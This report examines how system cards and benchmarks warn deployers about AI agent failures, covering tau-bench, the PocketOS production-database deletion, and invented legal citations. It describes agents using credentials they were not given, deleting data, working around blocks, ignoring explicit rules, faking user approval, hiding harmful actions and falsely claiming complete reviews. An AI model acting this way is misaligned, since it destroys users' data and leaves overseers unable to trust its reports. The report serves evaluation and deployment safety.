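Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the other 10% has the same average as one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, but its pass^8 is 90%. If all tasks are equally common, both agents will fail about 100 of every 1,000 customers. The consistent agent is much easier to deploy, because a company can try each task once, find the ones that fail, and send those to a person. The erratic agent would pass most of those trials, but no task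 would be safe to leave to it.

Readers also have to distinguish pass^k from pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is about 66%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works. A customer asking for a refund usually gets one attempt, and it takes effect immediately. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, reports both measures on tau2-bench for up to four attempts, separately for each type of business.

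In the original 2024 results, even leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 was below 25% in retail. Models have since become much better at using tools, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time matters at any level of ability. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each attempt at every task would still have a pass^8 of only about 92%.

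When a system card or launch post gives a success rate without mentioning repeated attempts, readers will naturally take it as the single-attempt rate. From a single-attempt score of 90%, a deployer can conclude only that pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, is between 43% and 90%. Developers sometimes report both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results, as Anthropic did for prompt injection in the Opus 5 card. A retailer would want both for refunds.

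### What the scores leave out

Even a perfect pass^8 would apply only to the benchmark's own tasks, some of which have been faulty. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that tau-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve and tasks with more than one right outcome, despite revisions. Unsolvable tasks lower even a flawless agent's score, but the paper also finds that the way tau-bench combines scores overestimates some models. An earlier extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. A shop that serves customers in another language therefore has less evidence of how well an agent will perform.

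The simulated customers are a more basic problem. *Lost in Simulation* concludes in its subtitle that they are "unreliable proxies for human users". A model playing a customer has a written goal and nothing at stake, whereas Moffatt was arranging travel on the day of a death in the family, and the UK customer supposedly bargained for an hour. Real customers also leave out details, misunderstand the options and lose their temper. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines the same 165 retail and airline tasks and adds a survey after each conversation, where people or simulated users rate the agent's performance. The survey could catch problems that checking the database would miss, such as an agent that reached the right outcome but left the customer confused.

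The benchmark also assumes that the policy is correct, since the agent gets one set of rules and is graded against them. A real company may have an old refund policy in its help pages and a new one in its terms, and a bot that follows the old one perfectly will mislead customers. The company's tests will miss this if they grade the bot's answers against the outdated page.

### Can only the deployer test its own policies?

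For many of these failures, developers can reasonably reply that they cannot know Air Canada's rule on bereavement fares, New York's rules on tips or the largest discount a shop will accept, so only the deployer can test whether a bot gets them right. Journalists' tests of MyCity support this argument, because they found serious errors just by asking it questions. The city could have done the same before launch and had its own lawyers check the answers.

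A useful test would need to be fairly large. If a bot gets 1% of customers' questions wrong, a random sample of 100 questions has a 63% chance of revealing at least one error, and it takes about 300 to raise that to 95%. The test would also need to repeat questions. If the bot gets a certain question wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks it eight times still has a 43% chance of seeing only correct answers. An airline could manage this, but a small shop would struggle, and it would have to start again whenever its vendor switched to a different model.

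The reply also works better for misstated rules than for invented ones. A deployer can list its own policies but not every question they fail to cover, and Cursor's staff would have had to think of asking about a fault they hadn't yet found. A developer is better placed to help here, because how often a model makes up an answer when its documents contain none is partly a property of the model, and a developer can measure it across thousands of fictional companies. The rate would differ for any particular deployer, but deployers could still use it to judge whether unanswerable questions deserve most of their testing.

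Deployers that can test a chatbot don't always act on the results. By the time of the Comptroller's audit, New York had spent $100 million on the wider MyCity project, and journalists had given the city a list of specific chatbot errors. Mayor Eric Adams, whose administration launched the chatbot, said in 2024 that he had given his team the journalists' whole story and told them to fix the problems. The audit, published almost two years later, still described a chatbot that couldn't give consistent answers.

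## Did system cards warn of coding agents that delete data?

System cards did warn of this in general terms. Before a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database on April 24, 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published system cards that discussed destructive or risky actions nobody had asked for. But one bad command led to a 30-hour outage largely because of problems with access keys and backups, and the hosting company's manual described those dangers better than any system card did.

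### The deletion at PocketOS

Two people close to the incident have published accounts, and each had a reason to blame the other's company. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data, gave his company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

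According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data. For that it needed an API token, which works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's API deleted the production data without requiring confirmation.

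When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The evidence for the token and the command is stronger, since Railway confirms both.

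Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't, so every token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab writes that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway's account is more specific, and Crane probably didn't know about the narrower tokens. But as Abdelwahab describes them, those tokens are limited by where they work, not by which commands they can issue. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains in production, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. So Crane may well be right that Railway offered no token for domains alone.

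The accounts also differ on the backups, mainly because Crane wrote first. Railway stored its ordinary volume backups on the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, and Crane spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all of the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the command had made the backups look unavailable. The harm was therefore the outage and the manual work, rather than the permanent data loss Crane had feared.

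### The founder's permissions or the vendors' products?

Crane blames the vendors. PocketOS had paid for the strongest model available, connected it through a popular editor, and written safety rules into the project's settings. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In December 2025, for example, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent went on to run more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. (This is Crane's summary, written in anger and partly from other users' posts, so it is better evidence that people had complained than of how often the editor failed.)

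Other developers blamed Crane. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, asked why PocketOS had stored the token in its code at all, though it also thought all-powerful tokens sounded like a terrible idea. On Railway's forum, sungkhum started a thread titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and someone replied that other customers should be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

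The criticism about backups is fair. A company whose customers can't operate without its database needs a recent copy with a different provider, and PocketOS's copy was three months old. The criticism about the token is weaker, because programmers often leave low-value keys in files and Crane believed the token was one of these.

Railway had less excuse, because a customer had reported the same accident 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on April 13, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume with the same API command and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, quoting API documentation that said so, and added that Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through its dashboard. Yet when Crane complained, Railway's chief executive replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".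 Within days, Railway had extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the API.

Railway's documentation therefore did well on three of the four tests. It named the type of failure by warning that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and it stated the condition, which was the use of the API. It did not need to give a rate, because the command worked every time. It failed on the fourth test, reach. Crane describes the line about backups as buried, and the agent's reply suggests that the agent never checked the documentation. Neither Anthropic nor any other model developer could have given this warning, because they had no way of knowing where Railway kept its backups.

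Railway's new recovery period doesn't cover data deleted from inside a database. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data this way asked for the same help PocketOS had received. Railway answered that the two situations were very different because its safeguards covered deletions of the volume itself. An agent with a database password could still delete data from inside the database.

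### What the cards had said by April 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, the day before the deletion, and has a section called "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions". OpenAI says its test measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destroying things by accident. For example, an agent would fail a test of this kind if it reset a folder to an earlier version and wiped out edits that a programmer had made while the agent was working there. OpenAI kept the section in the card for GPT-5.6.

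The section describes the right type of failure, but it would have done little to help PocketOS even with more than a day's notice. PocketOS used a different company's model, and a score for preserving a user's edits is weak evidence of whether an agent will search for a key and use it on a remote server.

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, gave a more relevant warning. It said the model was sometimes too eager to act in coding and computer use, and took risky steps without asking permission. In one example, similar to what happened at PocketOS, the model had no credentials for a task on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it found and used an access token that it knew belonged to someone else.

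That warning identifies the type of failure and partly describes the conditions for it, in which an agent can't finish a task with its own credentials but has access to others. The card presented such cases as examples, so a reader couldn't tell how often to expect them. The warning also seems not to have reached Crane, who quotes both Cursor's and Railway's documentation at some length but never mentions Anthropic's card.

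Crane could also have learned of the danger from other users. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier reports of agents that did damage with no attacker involved. The best known is Jason Lemkin's post from July 2025, *Replit Goes Rogue During a Code Freeze and Deletes Our Entire Database*. Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit, a service that builds and hosts software from written instructions. He had told its agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database and then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, although Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion.

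At Replit, the agent was working directly on live data, so it didn't have to find a key first. The problem was also easier to fix because Replit was both the product vendor and the host, and could separate test databases from live ones for all its customers. At PocketOS, Cursor controlled the agent and Railway controlled the API, and neither company could see the whole arrangement.

### How Anthropic measured destructive actions

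The most detailed test of this failure is in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out on June 9, 2026, more than six weeks after the PocketOS deletion. It can't count as a prediction of that incident, but it was available to anyone who set up a Claude agent afterwards. Anthropic ran the test in four steps:

1. It searched its own staff's sessions with Claude Code for cases where a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission or against an explicit rule. These included deleting files, altering production databases and bypassing Git hooks, which are automatic checks on changes to code.
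2. It cut off each session just before the destructive step.
3. The model under test carried on from there for up to eight actions. Another model, Opus 4.7, made up the results of most commands, so the agent couldn't destroy anything real.
4. Opus 4.7 then rated the actions from 0 to 10 on several scales, such as how destructive they were and how much they affected.

The limit of eight actions misses few cases, because in trial runs fewer than 2% of the continuations had their first destructive command after the eighth action. A model is also more likely to be destructive when it continues a session that it produced itself, so Anthropic used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

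Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to do wider damage, for example by changing a shared database rather than code on one computer. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression. A company choosing between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 could have learned from the card that the more capable model was riskier to trust with live data.

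The card is much less clear about the rate. Anthropic writes that destructiveness "remained rare" in absolute terms, and that it flagged 1–2% of sessions. The sentence doesn't make clear whether these were ordinary sessions or the deliberately difficult ones in the test. If they were ordinary sessions, flags would not be rare for a busy team. In 100 independent sessions, the chance of at least one flag would be 63% at a rate of 1% and 87% at a rate of 2%. But many of the flags might be for something as minor as a skipped check, and the card doesn't give the share that involved lost data.

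Better figures appear about a hundred pages earlier, in the chapter on whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers. The company took 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff, had Claude look for clear mistakes, and sorted these into groups. Five of the groups bear on whether an agent is safe to leave alone:

| Mistake | Uses out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
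| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

These figures are rates measured on real work, which is unusual in a system card, but they are rough. With only nine cases of working around a block, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.9%. Anthropic's engineers may also supervise an agent more closely than a small company would, and Claude may have missed mistakes by another version of Claude.

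In one of the nine cases, a written rule didn't stop the model, but software that enforced permissions did. Anthropic required two approvals for code written by an agent but only one for code written by a person. The model had saved a note to label its work as the user's, and it followed the note. A permission check then blocked the change.

In a simulated test described elsewhere in the card, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but its usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It searched the system, found another employee's GitHub token, and used it despite calling this "ethically questionable" in its reasoning. This resembles the PocketOS incident, but the card's section on destructive actions offers no advice about keys, permissions or backups. Elsewhere, Anthropic does advise deployers about a different risk, recommending against giving these models powerful tools along with information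 that looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing, because the models may report it to outsiders.

### Less reckless, but no better at following rules

When Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, it reported that reckless behaviour was significantly down. But it also found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did, and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

Reckless tool use and ignoring explicit constraints are separate measures in the same automated audit. One model invents situations and plays the user, Opus 5 responds, and a third model scores the conversation. Reckless tool use means taking consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. Ignoring explicit constraints means breaking a rule written by the user or deployer. An agent that deletes a folder nobody mentioned is reckless, and if its instructions said "delete nothing",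 it has also ignored a constraint.

The scores run from 0 to 10 and are averages over about 3,200 investigations, so a lower score could mean fewer reckless actions or milder ones. The scenarios include continuations of real sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, which makes the audit harder than ordinary work. Anthropic states that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A deployer can't convert them into an expected number of deletions.

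For a company in Crane's position, the measure that hadn't improved since Opus 4.8 was probably the more important one. PocketOS already had written rules, and the agent broke them. The Opus 5 card includes an example of how that can happen. The model had a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals didn't carry over. The user had asked it to "clean up the batch" one turn earlier. The model repeated the rule in its reasoning, concluded that the earlier request was enough authorisation, and deleted 120 jobs. The user may well have wanted the jobs deleted, so this isn't clearly a case of lost data, but the model still acted without the confirmation the rule required.

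A rule that requires the agent to ask first can also fail if the agent makes up the approval. Pilot users of Mythos 5 reported rare cases in which the model hallucinated that somebody had requested or approved a risky action. In one session that Anthropic's monitoring caught, the model made up a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, and then made the change. This evidence supports Crane's first demand after the deletion, that destructive commands should need a confirmation the agent can't supply, such as a text message to the owner.

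OpenAI also reports progress, but its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to use because it groups data loss with other harmful actions. Results for the whole group could improve even if data loss stayed just as common.

### Harmful behaviour after ordinary errors

The PocketOS agent was doing routine work until it hit a credential error. Jha and colleagues tested whether errors like this trigger harmful behaviour more generally. They ran agents in software containers that could reach most of the internet, and introduced seven common faults, such as a missing file, a web page that returned a "not found" message, or a document the agent had no permission to open. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them to do anything harmful.

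In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent did something that the researchers rated as medium or high in severity. The errors seem to have been the main cause, since the researchers used the same method on 406 successful runs without an error and found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Errors also made the runs two to three times as long, and harmful runs were longer than harmless ones, which suggests that the harmful behaviour starts when an agent begins to explore.

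In one run, an agent lacked permission to open a local file. It searched the computer, read a system log, and discovered that it could act as an administrator. It then printed every stored setting, including the secret it was looking for and the researchers' own OpenAI key. During the preparations, another agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in the researcher's GitHub account. One was a well-known AI safety benchmark that contained requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and campus security eventually got involved.

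The 65% doesn't measure data loss, because the list of 13 harmful behaviours doesn't include deleting data. It does include searching unrelated folders, emailing strangers and weakening access controls. In some tasks the file had never existed, so an agent could succeed only by stopping. A language model labelled the behaviours. Its labels matched those of human experts for 96.5% of a sample of 260 behaviours, but they matched a second model's labels on whether a run was harmful only 82% of the time. Most of the runs used OpenAI's GPT-5, and the only evidence about Claude comes from a pilot of 80 runs with Opus 4.8.

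The cards cover this type of failure. Anthropic's examples include blocked tools and borrowed tokens, and Jha and colleagues note that the card for Mythos Preview had already described harmful attempts to complete a task by unwanted means. But the cards don't give a rate for how often this happens in sessions where something goes wrong. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% for attempts to get around restrictions is a share of all monitored completions, most of which presumably met no obstacle.

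If one completion in 1,000 runs into a block, and the model tries to get around 5% of them, attempts would appear in 0.005% of completions, well below Anthropic's ceiling. But a deployer whose agent ran into 100 blocks in a month should expect about five attempts. Small companies with old scripts, expired passwords and half-finished migrations may have a lot of blocks. A rate per block would let them make this estimate, and Anthropic could probably calculate one from its existing monitoring.

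Users often can't rely on the agent to tell them afterwards that it did something harmful. Across all models, agents mentioned only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final messages. Even when they had completed the harmful action, they left this out 41% of the time. Some damage is hard to overlook even if the agent doesn't report it, such as PocketOS's missing database.

### Claims of work that the agent didn't do

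Agents can also claim to have checked things that they never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It matters for data loss because people decide what an agent may delete partly based on what it has told them. If an agent reports that it has reviewed every file and that a folder is unused, the user may approve a deletion that the evidence doesn't support.

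The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of whether payment software was ready for release. The eight commercial models ran in their own developers' command-line tools, as they would for a customer. Each set of files fit in every model's context window. A program checked each run's log and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It classed an incomplete run as misleading if the report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

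In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. The reports on 80.4% of those incomplete runs were misleading, and about two thirds of the misleading ones explicitly claimed a full review. Results for some of the models were:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
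| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 80% |

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had touched every file missed 32% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, at 77%, but their users knew that the rest still needed review.

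Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent work. They used only five tasks, which they made long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

Both developers' cards mention false reports of success. Anthropic's audit includes a score for false claims that a task is complete, and Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour in coding traffic. Anthropic's comparison between its models holds up reasonably well. The Opus 5 card reports a substantial improvement in how readily the model discloses bad or lazy work, and Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports of any model in the study.

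However, the card for Fable 5 is a poor guide to how often the model claims to have done work it hasn't. In Anthropic's 886 everyday uses, the model reported unfinished or unchecked work as complete 1.8% of the time. In one case it told a user that a revised revenue report was "verified end-to-end" without running it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it. In the review tasks, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 runs out of 100, more than 20 times as often. Both figures can be right. Most everyday requests don't involve reading dozens of files, and Anthropic relied on Claude to spot false claims, while the study used logs to count the files read. But a company that relied on the card's rate when using Fable 5 to check a large codebase before a cleanup would have trusted the agent's reports far too much.

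## Why do invented legal citations continue despite the warnings?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its announcement warned that plausible-sounding but incorrect answers were a known limitation. A few months later, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their brief cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such incidents, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when the court and the opposing lawyers questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

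OpenAI's warning identified the type of failure, at least for a reader who realised that an incorrect answer could be an entire invented court case. It gave no error rate and did not indicate that questions about hard-to-find precedents were riskier than most. News coverage of *Mata* was a far more vivid warning, and the programmer Simon Willison assumed it would deter many lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he later called naive (Willison, 2025). By then the database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from May 2025 alone.

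### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had noticed there was little data on hallucinations in law and wanted to know whether they were a real issue. His count reached about 712 decisions in late December 2025, 1,455 by May 17, 2026, 2,184 by October 10, and 2,334 by November 23. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, found that 1,492 of the entries listed in October came from the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate list of UK cases that reached 100 that month, including some that are only suspected.

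Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer, and only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. The database can't include fake citations that nobody noticed, or those in letters of advice that never reached a court. It covers the United States better than other countries because court information is easier to get there.

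The early growth is partly due to Charlotin starting to look for cases in 2025. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 that year. More recently, cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

He may be right, but delays in finding cases could explain much of the fall. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database listed about 712 at the end of December. If the quarterly totals are based on decision dates, Charlotin must have found about 230 of those earlier decisions after December. Just 86 late additions would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's current total.

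Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Clio, which sells software to law firms, supports this view in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It counts about 955 documented hallucinations among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. That rate is of little use to a law firm because most of those cases presumably contained no AI-written argument. If one case in 100 did, the rate would be about one in 420, and it would still leave out every fake that escaped notice. Nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI, so the true rate could be much higher. The database also can't include the lawyers who heard about *Mata*, checked their citations and removed the fakes.

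### Who files them, and with which tools?

Vaquill AI counted 885 US entries (59%) in which the party was representing themselves. These litigants have little reason to read guidance from a bar association, and many use AI because they can't afford a lawyer.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn at Stanford, examines the law firms and government offices involved in 114 US cases from the database, covering June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the false material in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%.

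These figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up a large part of almost any sample. A large firm also has more people who might catch an invented citation before it reaches the court. But she found that in many cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong. The American Bar Association had issued a formal opinion on the subject in July 2024, but the warning hadn't reached those lawyers.

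Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, AI products from the legal research service Westlaw in six, and those from its competitor LexisNexis in three. Vaquill AI's count a year later is similar. Among 117 US lawyer entries that named a tool, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold specifically to lawyers. Avoiding ChatGPT therefore isn't enough to prevent invented citations, though we can't tell from these counts which tool makes the most mistakes, because most decisions don't name one.

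### Rulings from 2026

In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit appeals court, as quoted by Vaquill AI, wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A lawyer who had followed the news about ChatGPT could easily have thought that a specialist product was the safe alternative.

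Two months earlier, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit had imposed a $2,500 penalty on a lawyer who named two legal research services, Casetext and vLex, among her sources. The court didn't determine which source had produced the errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the same court said that month that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. This could also explain the falling count, since anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed.

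In an English case from the autumn, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to use a chatbot, and she would have had no reason to look for a system card or read a warning in a chatbot's terms of use.

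The person who signs a filing may also not know how someone else wrote it. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them after the third said he had received the brief at the last minute.

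Courts tend to impose heavier penalties for what lawyers do after someone spots an invented citation. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI when they asked to correct their filing. In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). These rulings give lawyers a strong reason to be honest about invented citations, but little information about how often a tool produces them.

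### How system cards measure hallucination

In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measures factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics. The test is closed-book, meaning that the model has to answer without web search or documents. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or, if the model declined to answer, withheld.

With three possible results, a model can become more accurate and more prone to hallucinate at the same time. Here are two invented models, each with 100 questions:

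| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 25 |
| Withheld | 30 | 15 |
| Net score (correct minus wrong) | 30 | 35 |
| Wrong, out of all answers given | 28.6% | 29.4% |
| Wrong, out of all questions not answered correctly | 40% | 62.5% |

The newer model is more accurate, but it also guesses more often. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% for the older model. A developer could truthfully advertise the rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, or the higher net score, without mentioning that wrong answers had risen by a quarter.

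Opus 5 follows this pattern. Anthropic reports that its accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 answered 17 more of every 100 questions than Opus 4.8 did, with 11 more correct answers and six more wrong ones. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.49. A model could get that score with 49% correct and none wrong, or with about 74% correct and 25% wrong, so readers also need the breakdown, which Anthropic provides in a chart.

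Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones, and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer compared with the benefit of a correct one. Withheld answers count as zero, so the value of a model to its user is

$$C - wW$$

The net score uses $w = 1$. The two models in the table are equally good when $w$ is 2, and the older one is better when $w$ is higher. For Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, again assuming percentage points, the break-even value is about 1.8. A student preparing for a quiz might set $w$ below that. A lawyer who could lose a client or be suspended over one fake case would set it far higher, and on this test would be better off with the older model.

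Other Anthropic models show a similar trade-off. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it doesn't know. On another test, 100Q-Hard, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which cites the model's system card. If the rest of its answers were wrong, it got 27% of the questions wrong. Opus 4.6 answered only 41% correctly.

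OpenAI's deployment simulation study found a much lower rate in ordinary use. By a narrow definition, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in only about 0.3% of real ChatGPT replies. Most ChatGPT conversations don't ask for obscure facts from memory, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's model is far more truthful than Anthropic's. A lawyer's request for a precedent on an unusual point is probably more like the closed-book test than the average conversation.

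Anthropic also found signs that a model can internally represent facts as fabricated while making them up. Researchers examined transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. They found this pattern repeatedly, but the transcripts weren't a random sample, so this can't show how often it happens. The finding suggests that a developer might be able to detect some fabrications that look convincing to a lawyer.

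### From a short question to a legal brief

Even an accurate closed-book score doesn't reliably predict how many false citations a brief will contain. A model can decline to answer a single factual question with little downside. But a brief needs a complete argument with support for each point, and a model that left gaps would seem to have done the job badly. That could make it more likely to invent cases, although closed-book scores don't measure how much more likely.

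A brief also gives the model many chances to go wrong. If each of 20 citations has an independent 99% chance of being right, the brief has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad one. At 90% per citation, which would be a high score on many benchmarks, that rises to 88%. The lawyer in a New York appeal called *LeTennier* told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the 23 fake citations in the papers, many filed after the lawyer had learned of the problem, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

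A model with a search tool has less need to remember cases, so the closed-book figure probably overstates how often a model with a good legal database will invent one. The size of the reduction depends on the database and on whether the model searches it, both of which can vary by vendor.

Search is less help when the model misdescribes a case that exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sets out which check catches which mistake:

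| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A citation lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how courts have treated it since |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool covers more than 18 million citations. A careful lawyer could use it to remove every invented case from a brief, but the other three kinds of mistake would remain. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure any of these three directly, since its questions don't require a model to read a judgment and apply it to a dispute.

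### What the legal benchmarks measure

The one test of legal work in the Opus 5 card is the Legal Agent Benchmark. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built it from more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of practice. Each task works as follows:

1. The model gets a short request, written as a partner might write it to a junior lawyer.
2. It searches a fixed set of documents, such as emails, templates and procedural files.
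3. It produces the document that the partner asked for.
4. Another model grades the document against a checklist written by experts, with between 23 and 194 criteria and a median of 56.

A task counts as a success only if the document meets every criterion. Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria on average but succeeded at only 23.6% of the tasks. At that average, it would miss about three or four criteria on a checklist of median length. If the misses were spread at random, even the shortest checklists would be fully met only about 23% of the time, and a median one about 3% of the time. So the misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks. A supervising lawyer would want to know which ones, but Anthropic doesn't break the results down by area of practice.

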